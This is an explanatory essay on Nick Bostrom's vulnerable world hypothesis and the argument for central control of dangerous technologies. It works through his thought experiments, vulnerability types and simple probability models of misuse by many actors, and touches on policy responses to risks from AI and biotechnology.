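# Can a dangerous technology be kept safe by restricting who has it? The argument for central control and its assumptions

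## What does the argument for central control say?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless states first gain much stronger powers to police individuals and to bind one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in *Global Policy*. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and partly because the weapons are so hard to make. If a weapon of similar power were easy to make, almost anyone might have one, and the usual controls, such as secrecy, licences and export restrictions, might not be enough to keep it from dangerous people. The argument for central control starts from this possibility, and its conclusion is that a single authority, able to enforce its decisions everywhere, would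 have to decide who may hold such a technology.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

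### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by arranging a battery, a piece of metal and some glass in the right way, and asks what Szilard could do if he were the first to realise it.

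The hypothetical Szilard first tries secrecy. He can ask the physicists most likely to have the same idea to stop publishing, as the real Szilard did. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would let more people in on the secret. Physics also keeps advancing, so any inventive science student could soon work out what took a genius in 1933.

Szilard goes to Albert Einstein, and they write to President Roosevelt, as they did in real history. The real US government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. In the thought experiment, it tries to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. It cannot explain the ban publicly without revealing the secret. Suppose Roosevelt still finds the political support and the Supreme Court upholds the ban. University physics departments close, and groups of excluded doctoral students wonder what was so dangerous. Some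 of them work it out. Some of those tell colleagues to impress them, or an opponent of the ban publishes the secret on principle. Staff at the government laboratories accidentally reveal information, and spies carry the secret abroad, where scientists would eventually have discovered it anyway.

The remaining option is to restrict the ingredients. No government could take metal out of circulation. It could stop glass production and send the police to seize windows and batteries, but broken glass would remain scattered around for years and some people would hide their batteries in time. Bostrom thinks the political will for such a campaign would probably appear only after a few cities had been destroyed. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then destroy more. In his optimistic version, society ends up without electricity or glass, its cities are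 abandoned, and the ban is enforced with paid informers, frequent police raids and execution on the spot for possession. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together, but the knowledge survives and threatens whoever rebuilds.

The story is useful mainly because each measure fails for a different reason. Secrecy fails because other people can make the same discovery. The research ban fails because some people evade it and it doesn't apply in other countries. Confiscation fails because the ingredients are everywhere. But Bostrom stipulates all of these conditions, so the story is no evidence that any real technology meets them. The real atomic bomb met only some of them. Secrecy failed quickly, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war with help from spies, and Bostrom notes that it would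 have managed without them within another year or two. But a bomb required fissile material, which is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce and visible input that everyone seeking the capability must obtain. As far as anyone knows, no group other than a state has ever had a nuclear weapon.

### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the way the world is arranged now.

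Bostrom defines that condition by three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve their coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake. The third is diversity of motive. The many actors, both individuals and states, have the usual wide range of human motives. Many want money, power, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

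Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over the people within them. Even well-run states do not prevent every murder. They can tolerate this at present because a murderer kills few people, but they could not if murderers had weapons of mass destruction.

Bostrom counts as "devastation" any event at least as bad as one that kills 15 per cent of the world's people, or one that cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population. The Great Depression lowered world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

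Bostrom deliberately sets the bar for disaster lower than human extinction, because he thinks a disaster well short of extinction would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. The lower bar makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also makes the disaster smaller when someone weighs it against the dangers of those measures. A person who fears a permanent world tyranny could accept the hypothesis as Bostrom defines it and still prefer to risk the disaster.

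The definition also gives no date and names no technology, so a century without a catastrophe would not refute Bostrom's hypothesis. Bostrom does allow that particular vulnerabilities can begin and end. In the easy-nukes world, the danger begins with the discovery and ends when people can afford to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such defence is possible and the technology is not lost, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

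### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. In Type-2a, "safe first strike", a few powerful actors have the means to devastate civilisation and face incentives to use them. In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a vast number of people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees, rather than the roughly three he would otherwise expect. In Type-0, "surprising strangelets", a technology carries a hidden danger that well-meaning people set off by accident. An example would be a particle-physics experiment that started a process converting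 the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

The argument for central control applies mainly to Type-1, where the danger comes from the number of people who hold the technology. In Type-2b, almost everyone can already do the harmful thing, and a government can usually hold polluters to account afterwards. In Type-0, as Bostrom defines it, the people in charge would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the harms, and a world authority could make the same mistake.

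In Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, the more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If anyone could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons, it might well not be vulnerable, since most cities would probably survive. But if those five people could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. Devastation with city-destroying bombs would take hundreds of attackers, but they would not need to know of one another.

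Type-2a matters because it describes a case in which limiting a technology to a few holders does not make it safe. The Cold War had two main holders of nuclear weapons, and at the peak in 1986 there were some 70,000 warheads. Nuclear strategists commonly hold that the balance stayed fairly stable from the mid-1960s because each side could still retaliate after absorbing an attack, in large part thanks to missile submarines. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then have come through relatively unharmed, or believed so, and fear alone could have pushed either side into war. He argues that a handful of holders would be no great cause for alarm if only one in a million of those able to launch a first strike would ever choose to, but that even a few are dangerous when the incentive would move an ordinary leader.

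Researchers disagree about how close the real Cold War came to nuclear war. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by the researcher Lundgren that the two superpowers had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding it, and the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the risk was very low all along. Restricting a technology to a few states also does not restrict it to a few people. During the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Cutting the holders of a dangerous technology from millions to a few may therefore only replace a Type-1 problem with a Type-2a one, unless something also constrains those few.

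### Restriction, preventive policing and central control

Much of the disagreement about this argument comes from running together three different things that a government might do.

Restriction means limiting who can obtain the knowledge, materials, equipment or (for AI) models needed for a capability. It applies before anyone is in a position to do harm. Bostrom's examples come from biology: background checks on staff in certain laboratories, licences for amateurs who modify genes, and a few closely monitored firms that synthesise DNA for customers, so that people do not buy their own synthesis machines.

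Preventive policing means watching and intercepting people reliably enough to stop almost every attempt before it succeeds. It assumes that some people have the capability or could get it. Ordinary policing is much weaker because it relies heavily on catching offenders afterwards to deter others. Someone who does not mind dying is hard to deter, and an arrest is of little use after a sufficiently large disaster.

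Central control is an arrangement in which one authority or tight coalition decides who may hold the capability and can enforce this everywhere. Bostrom instead uses the term "global governance", and says that as far as the hypothesis goes, either strong multilateral institutions or one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency could provide it.

For the worst Type-1 cases, such as a germ that can kill billions after one release, Bostrom wants both a global authority and policing that reaches individuals. The policing he has in mind amounts to real-time surveillance of everybody. Perfect preventive policing in one country would not be enough, because a single state that declined to police its citizens would leave everyone exposed. Bostrom likens such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it is well governed in other respects and declines out of respect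 for privacy. Strong policing at home also does nothing to stop states from attacking one another, and it may make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A world authority that could command governments but could not see what individuals were doing could stop an arms race and still miss a lone attacker.

Bostrom argues that restriction is not enough on its own. He considers several measures milder than central control and concludes that none is a general solution. Censorship does not prevent rediscovery. Control of materials and instruments is "a great way" to deal with some threats but useless against others, whose ingredients are already widespread in the economy. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual even if the police are certain to catch every offender. Greater caution by one laboratory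 or government does little if the next one to get the technology is less careful.

The word "general" matters there because a measure can fall short of being general and still be good enough for every dangerous technology that actually turns up. Bostrom partly concedes this. He says some black balls might at first need specialist equipment and training, and close screening of the people in the relevant laboratories could then cut the risk for several years while governments prepared something more lasting. Whether those years would be enough depends on what else is developed in the meantime, such as a good defence.

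### The argument in five premises

Two terms make the argument easier to state. A decisive capability is one with which a single actor or small group could do harm on the scale of a civilisation that others could not stop in time. An actor is any person, group, firm, state or machine that can decide on its own to use it. The argument then has five premises:

1. A decisive capability will come that is easy to use, vastly destructive and hard to defend against.
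2. Many independent actors will obtain it unless something stops them.
3. Some of those actors would misuse it, on purpose or by mistake.
4. Restriction short of central control cannot keep it from them for long.
5. Central control can, at a cost smaller than the disaster.

Premises 1 to 3 are meant to show that doing nothing ends in disaster, since even a small chance of misuse per actor becomes a near-certainty given enough actors and years. Premise 4 rules out the moderate remedy. Premise 5 is needed because the remaining remedy, central control, is alarming, and adopting it would not be justified if it failed or did as much harm as the disaster it is meant to prevent.

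Stated this way, the argument can be challenged at every step. If defence turns out to be easy, premise 1 fails and it hardly matters how many people hold the weapon. If the capability can only be acquired through a chokepoint, premise 4 may fail, as it arguably has for nuclear weapons over some eighty years. The words "for long" also matter, because restriction may only have to last until a vaccine or a patch exists. Premise 5 combines the claim that central control would work with the claim that it would prevent more harm than it causes, even counting the chance that the controller itself does the damage.

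The vulnerable world hypothesis roughly corresponds to the first four premises together. Bostrom also defends the first half of the fifth, since he holds that strong preventive policing and effective global governance would together stabilise the world against most vulnerabilities, but he does not defend the second half.

The worry is older than his paper. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals, who would need only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Martin Rees (2003) imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one person's irrational act or error could kill everyone. He added that such an unstable situation might never arise, because society could break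 down under smaller attacks first.

People who accept something like premises 1 to 3 have proposed very different remedies. Joy wanted humanity to give up certain lines of research altogether. Because the technologies are commercial and widely spread, he expected that checking compliance would take inspection on an unprecedented scale and would reduce privacy and freedom of action. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and applies the same reasoning to AI. He fears that a capable model could lead an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and writes of the motive to kill on a huge scale that "it only has to materialize once". Yet the remedies he proposes are safeguards on the models, transparency laws with room for stricter ones later, some international cooperation and better biological defences. None of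 these is central control, so someone can fully share the fear and still reject premise 4 or premise 5.

### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question. He says that, given the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, but he does not claim that it is true. When Gulan Media asked him whether the world is already vulnerable in this sense (*Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, 2026), he answered that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from that stage.

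He says that his reflections give a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, but he does not recommend central control all things considered. Among the opposing reasons, he notes that despots could use the same tools to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. He says little about these dangers, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are slight.

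One of the paper's policy points is that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with black balls that put mass destruction in everyone's hands. Without that condition, the sentence would read as a proposal. For practical purposes, Bostrom suggests that people might start with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials, protecting whistleblowers better, and speeding up defensive technologies relative to dangerous ones. But he thinks these would cover only some scenarios, perhaps temporarily, and that deep changes in policing and governance may be the only route to general protection.

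He also says that the strength of his reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance therefore has about a fifth as much reason to want central control, on these grounds, as someone who gives it 50 per cent. Both still have to weigh that reason against what they think a world authority might do with its power.

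## Why would disaster become near-certain if many actors held the capability?

The claim that small chances of misuse add up to near-certain disaster rests on a short calculation, which came out of work on the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that Earth seems to be an ordinary planet, yet astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, proposed that every species that reaches the space age almost immediately uses its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and is destroyed when some individual uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone. Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, generalised the idea into a model with two parameters. E is the number of actors who hold a decisive capability, and P, the misuse rate, is the chance per year that any given actor triggers the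 disaster, by intent or by error.

### The basic model

The chance that one actor gets through a year without triggering the disaster is 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, the chance that all E of them get through y years is that number multiplied by itself once for every actor in every year:

survival = (1 − P)^(Ey)

When P is small, the chance of surviving y years is very close to e^(−EPy), where e is about 2.718. Setting this chance to one half and solving for y gives a median time to disaster of about 0.7/(EP) years. The average time is 1/(EP) years.

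The risk depends only on the product EP, which is roughly the number of triggering acts to expect in a year. Having ten times as many holders therefore raises the risk as much as making each existing holder ten times as likely to misuse the capability.

In one of Sotos's cases, 10,000 actors each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of triggering the disaster. EP is then 0.001, the risk reaches 1 per cent after about ten years, and the median time to disaster is nearly 700 years. To gauge how large E might be, Sotos counted the people who had published papers on genetic techniques in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. He found about 1.56 million, of whom some 180,000 had written five or more. The table applies the formula to this case, to both counts at the same misuse rate, and to a million actors at a rate ten times higher.

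| Actors (E) | Misuse rate per year (P) | Risk in the first year | Median time to disaster | Chance of surviving a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 693 years | 90% |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.8% | 39 years | 17% |
| 1.56 million | 1 in 10 million | 14% | 4.4 years | 1 in 6 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 63% | 8 months | effectively zero |

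The count of authors is a rough guess at how many people could make a civilisation-ending pathogen if the technique became routine laboratory work. As far as anyone knows, nobody on the list can make one today. Many people listed on a genetics paper did the statistics or ran the clinic, and could not build a virus. But company scientists often don't publish, and better tools could give the same abilities to people who have never written a paper. P is even less certain, since nobody has observed how people behave when they hold such a capability.

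Sotos concludes that the median survival time for human civilisation is decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. If every civilisation faces the same odds, the number of survivors halves with each median survival time, and after 80 halvings only one in a trillion trillion is left. Sotos notes that losses on this scale would fit the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever prevents almost all lifeless matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread visibly through space. The model could therefore explain why we see no other civilisations, but our failure to see any is only weak evidence for the model, because life may be rare.

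The world in the last row of the table would have to cut EP from 1 to about 0.001, or by 99.9 per cent, to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. If restriction alone had to achieve this, leakage (the share of would-be holders who get the capability anyway) could be no more than about a thousand people in the million. This limit assumes that the thousand are typical of the rest. People who break the law to obtain a weapon are probably more likely to use it than people who would have had it by default, so a restriction that lowers E can raise the average P among those who remain. Screening could have the opposite effect if it lets careful people through and keeps dangerous ones out.

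Other researchers have used similar reasoning for smaller disasters. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes a simple model in which AI help for relatively capable people might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, the median wait for such an epidemic would fall from about 460 years to about 70. Most epidemics would fall far short of devastating civilisation, so these figures are little guide to the disaster in Sotos's model, but they show how a yearly risk that sounds small can make an epidemic likely within a lifetime.

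### Independence and constant risk

The model assumes that actors decide independently, that E and P stay the same from year to year, and that a single success is enough to cause disaster. Each of these assumptions could be false, and some matter more than others.

If misuse comes in clusters, disaster is less likely in any given year than the model implies. For example, the million actors might still have an average misuse rate of one in a million, but with all the danger falling in one year out of ten, at random, when a war or a violent ideology raises everyone's rate to ten times the average. The yearly risk is then about 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent, because a bad year produces about ten attackers when one is enough to cause disaster. The chance of surviving a century is still only about 1 in 38,000. Clustering delays disaster, but it changes the long-run conclusion only if bad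 years are very rare.

Independence also affects what counts as an actor. If using the capability takes a team of five, then E is the number of teams that could form. A would-be attacker has to find four others who are skilled and willing, and risks exposure each time they approach someone. E could therefore be fairly small even for a technology that thousands of people understand, until somebody finds a way to use it alone.

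The assumption of constant risk is weaker. The number of holders usually grows as a technology matures. If E in the first row of the table doubled every decade, the median time to disaster would fall from 693 years to about 56. But EP can also fall. If it started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade because defences improved, the chance of disaster over all future time would be about 13 per cent. Eventual disaster is certain only if the yearly risks add up without limit, and they don't if they shrink fast enough. Sotos thinks defence may lag behind attack in biology, which would be a reason to expect no such fall, but the formula can't show whether it does.

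This is also why any claim that disaster is "near-certain" depends heavily on the number of years. If 10,000 actors each have a one in ten million chance of causing disaster each year, civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but very little chance of surviving 10,000 years. The poor odds over 10,000 years are a weak argument for drastic measures now, since much could change EP in the meantime. The argument for central control is more urgent if EP is closer to the values in the bottom rows of the table, where there would be no time to develop a defence.

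### When one success is not enough

Cooper's pathogen would need to succeed only once to cause devastation, while easy nukes would take hundreds of separate attackers. Bostrom says that if any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city, it almost follows from the law of large numbers that there would be that many attackers.

The argument depends heavily on the word "hundreds". When devastation requires that many successful attacks, the law of large numbers makes it nearly certain if the expected number is well above the threshold and nearly impossible if it is well below. Suppose that devastation takes 200 destroyed cities within a period too short for recovery, and that attackers act independently. If the expected number of successful attacks is 100, the actual number will usually fall between 80 and 120, and the chance that it reaches 200 is about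 one in a billion billion. If the expected number is 300, the chance that it stays below 200 is less than one in a billion. If the expected number is 200, the odds are about even.

Partial restriction can therefore be enough in this case. A government that kept the weapon from two thirds of would-be attackers would reduce the expected number of attacks from 300 to 100, and civilisation would almost certainly survive. The same cut would achieve nothing against a pathogen if one successful attack were enough to cause disaster, because disaster is as certain with 100 expected successes as with 300. Even a cut from three expected successes to one would lower the risk only from 95 to 63 per cent. Losing 100 cities would still be the worst event in history. Someone might argue that this justifies central control, but that is a different argument from the one about the fall of civilisation.

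The sharp line at 200 assumes that attackers don't influence one another, but they probably would. Bostrom points out that after one attack, destroying a city would be a "culturally salient affordance" everywhere, meaning that people would think of it as something they could do. Suppose each attack inspires, on average, r further attacks, each of which can inspire more. The expected total is then the number of original attacks divided by 1 − r. With 100 original attacks, the total is 125 if r is 0.2, and civilisation survives, but it is 250 if r is 0.6, and civilisation falls. If r reaches 1, the attacks continue until something else stops them.

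Nobody could know r in advance precisely enough for a government to safely aim for 150 expected attacks on the theory that the limit is 200, so it would want a wide margin. But attacks can also prompt efforts to prevent more of them. A world that had lost three cities would still have time to respond, and would probably have the political will to do so. If one successful attack is enough to cause the disaster, there is no chance to respond afterward, and the only warnings come from failed attempts.

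### Differences between actors, and uncertainty about all of them

Real people differ in their misuse rates. Sotos remarks that variation in this rate, P, always lowers the chance of survival. This is correct if the actors are independent, the differences between them are known, and their average rate stays the same. If two actors each have a 10 per cent chance of triggering the disaster, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other has none, it is 80 per cent. The chance of survival is the product of each actor's chance of not triggering the disaster, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. The effect is negligible when every individual rate is tiny, but large if a few people are almost certain to act.

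Sotos's remark does not hold for uncertainty about the rate that all the actors share. If the best estimate of EP is 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 per cent. But that estimate might be the average of two possibilities that seem equally likely. Either people are much safer than they look and EP is 0.1 per cent, or they are more dangerous and EP is 1.9 per cent. The chance of surviving a century is 90 per cent in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. The average is 53 per cent, well above 37. This happens because (1 − P)^n is a convex function of P. Its graph curves upwards, so the average of its values at two points is higher than its value at the midpoint.

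The gap grows with time. Over a thousand years, the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000 if EP is known to be 1 per cent, but 18 per cent under the two-way uncertainty. Nearly all of that 18 per cent comes from the possibility that people are safer than they look. So anyone who claims that disaster is near-certain needs to be confident that the misuse rate is not very low, and a high best estimate isn't enough. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that practically nobody would ever use the capability cannot consistently put the risk of disaster much above 80 per cent, however many actors and years there are.

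Survival is also evidence about the rate. In the same example, someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after a century without disaster, give the safer one a probability of about 86 per cent. This applies only if people had the capability during that century. The eighty or so years since Hiroshima are some evidence about the states that have had nuclear weapons, but almost none about what millions of individuals would do with them.

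The basic model assumes that every holder has an independent chance of misusing the capability each year, but the risk may instead come from a few people who are set on misusing it. Suppose each person who obtains the capability has a one-in-a-million chance of being a determined destroyer, who has an even chance of acting in any given year, and that everyone else would never act. With a million holders, the expected number of destroyers is one, but there is a 37 per cent chance that there are none. The risk in the first year is 39 per cent. If the same million people keep the capability and nobody else gets it, the total risk never rises above 63 per cent, even after a thousand years. A constant yearly risk of 39 per cent would leave practically no chance of surviving a century.

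*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes this kind of selection. As a group of people, animals or machines ages, the members at highest risk tend to die or leave first, so the group's overall risk can change differently from any individual's. With a dangerous capability, determined destroyers might leave the group because they die in a failed attempt or the police arrest them. But where a single success would end everything, the risk falls because survivors of ten quiet years have good reason to think that none of the current holders is a determined destroyer.

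But the holders would not stay the same. Students graduate, and stable people break down or join violent movements. If 3 per cent of the million were replaced each year by newcomers with the same odds of being destroyers, the risk would fall from 39 per cent in the first year to about 3 per cent a year after that, and the chance of surviving a century would be around 2 per cent. In this version, the risk depends mostly on how many different people ever hold the capability. A fixed group of vetted specialists is therefore much safer than a profession that keeps admitting new members, even if both are the same size at any one time.

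### Well-meaning actors

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a large number of actors is dangerous even when all of them want what is best for everyone. Suppose several people can each take some action on their own, and each will take it if they judge it beneficial on balance, but their judgements contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, it goes ahead whenever the most optimistic person wrongly judges it beneficial, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

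Take five laboratories that have each discovered how to make a virus spread more easily and are deciding whether to publish. Let the true value of publishing be −1, in some unit of benefit to the world, and let each laboratory's estimate be off by a random amount that follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A single laboratory then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. If p is that chance and N is the number of laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is

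1 − (1 − p)^N

which is the same formula as before, with honest mistakes in place of malice. With four laboratories it is almost exactly 50 per cent, with five it is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. Nobody in the example is reckless, and their estimates are right on average.

The example depends on the harm being about as large as a typical error. If the true value is −5, a well-meaning actor has less than a one-in-three-million chance of judging the act to be good, and even among a million actors there is only about a 25 per cent chance that at least one would. So if people's errors follow a bell curve, well-meaning actors are unlikely to commit very harmful acts by mistake. But errors may not follow a bell curve, because people sometimes misjudge things wildly, and the harm may be of a kind that none of them has thought of.

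Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Many others could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them had kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by keeping policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to judge whether that was a mistake, but the case shows that people can reveal weapons secrets for public-spirited reasons.

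The curse is easier to deal with than malice, because well-meaning people want to avoid it. If the five laboratories agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance of wrongly publishing would drop from 58 to about 3 per cent. They could also correct for the curse without talking to one another, if each asked what the action is likely to be worth given that everyone else has decided against it. Under one set of assumptions, each of two actors should go ahead only if its own estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. If the true value were −1, the threshold of 1 would cut the risk for four actors from 50 to about 9 per cent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the common habit of treating the curse as a flaw in any group of agents, when it afflicts those who act on their first impression and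 ignore the evidence in others' restraint.

Voluntary restraint of this kind has worked at least once in biology. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. No world authority had to impose the pause, which held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975. But such agreements work only among people who know they are in this situation and are willing to defer to others. If 95 per cent of researchers in a field of a million follow a norm, 50,000 are still free to act.

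*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, defends unilateral action in general, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse could still be real even if it usefully offset too much obedience in the past. The historical record is also a poor guide to a decisive capability, because a society that benefits from many good leaks can absorb a few bad ones, but it can't recover from a mistake that destroys it.

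The opposite of the unilateralist's curse occurs when a project needs everyone's consent, because a single actor who wrongly thinks it harmful can block it. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify and vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. This matters for central control because if a ban on some technology required unanimous agreement, it would be less likely to pass with more states involved, even if they all meant well.

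### Would it help to have fewer people who want to destroy the world?

If malice is the harder problem, one might try to reduce it directly, for instance by treating mental illness better or countering violent ideologies. Bostrom doubts this would help much, estimating that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, not counting indirect effects such as a more cooperative society.

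His reason is that nobody knows how destructive the technology will be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, which is called a log-uniform distribution. In his example, a technology that lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people might just as easily let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000.

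Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, which is a narrow band on this logarithmic scale. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If there are 1,000 willing and able attackers, they are enough whenever the number needed is between 1 and 1,000, which spans three orders of magnitude. With 500 attackers, the span shrinks to 2.7, so the risk falls by 10 per cent. Halving a million attackers shrinks it from 6 to 5.7, so the risk falls by 5 per cent. Bostrom does not spell out this calculation, but it reproduces his range.

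How much halving the number of attackers reduces the risk depends on how many there are. With ten attackers, halving them would cut the risk by 30 per cent. If one success is enough and the expected number of attackers is far below one, halving that number halves the risk. The argument is therefore strongest if the apocalyptic residual is large, and Bostrom's figures do not apply to a world in which such people are extremely rare. In some cases halving would do even less than he says. If each attacker can kill a million people, about 1,200 attacks would reach his 15 per cent threshold for devastation, and cutting 5,000 attackers to 2,500 would make no difference.

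The log-uniform assumption expresses ignorance, and Bostrom says only that people should "arguably" adopt it. Someone who knew more about the technology could reach a very different answer. In the earlier example with a threshold of 200 cities, halving the expected number of attacks from 300 to 150 would turn almost certain devastation into almost certain survival.

Bostrom applies the argument to motives, but it also applies to access, because the number of attackers is the number of holders multiplied by the share of them who would attack. On his assumption, keeping the capability from half of its would-be holders would help about as little as halving the number of people who want to use it. By contrast, a chokepoint that reduced the number of holders from a million to ten would cut it by a factor of 100,000.

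## Should we expect a capability that is easy, destructive and hard to defend against?

All these calculations assume a decisive capability. Premise 1 is that such a capability will arrive and will be easy to use, vastly destructive and hard to defend against. Many technologies have one or two of these properties, but as far as anyone knows, none yet has all three. For example, matches are easy to use, and hydrogen bombs are vastly destructive and almost impossible to stop. The most plausible candidate is an engineered pathogen, and the biggest uncertainty about it is how long defence would lag behind.

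### What the past record shows

Humanity has made millions of inventions without destroying itself. The nearest cases Bostrom can find are European expansion and Easter Island. The inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and fight far from home were ruinous for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples hadn't made them. The people of Easter Island may have caused their own collapse by cutting down their forests, but that disaster was local.

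How reassuring this is depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose every new invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and someone starts out thinking that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n safe inventions, the chance that the next m will also be safe is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a million safe inventions, the risk from the next one is about one in a million, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next million is about one half. Suppose a second person starts with even odds that there are no black balls at all, and otherwise agrees with the first. After the same million inventions, they would put the chance that black balls exist at about one in a million. We can't tell from statistics on past inventions which of them started with the better assumption.

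The record is also biased, because only survivors can look back. If ninety of a hundred civilisations had destroyed themselves before reaching our stage, historians in the other ten would all find a clean record. This is a reason to discount the evidence but not to ignore it. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The bias also hardly applies to disasters that leave most people alive. A catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold for devastation would kill 15 per cent of humanity and leave 85 per cent alive to record it, so survivorship bias does little to explain why no invention has yet caused one.

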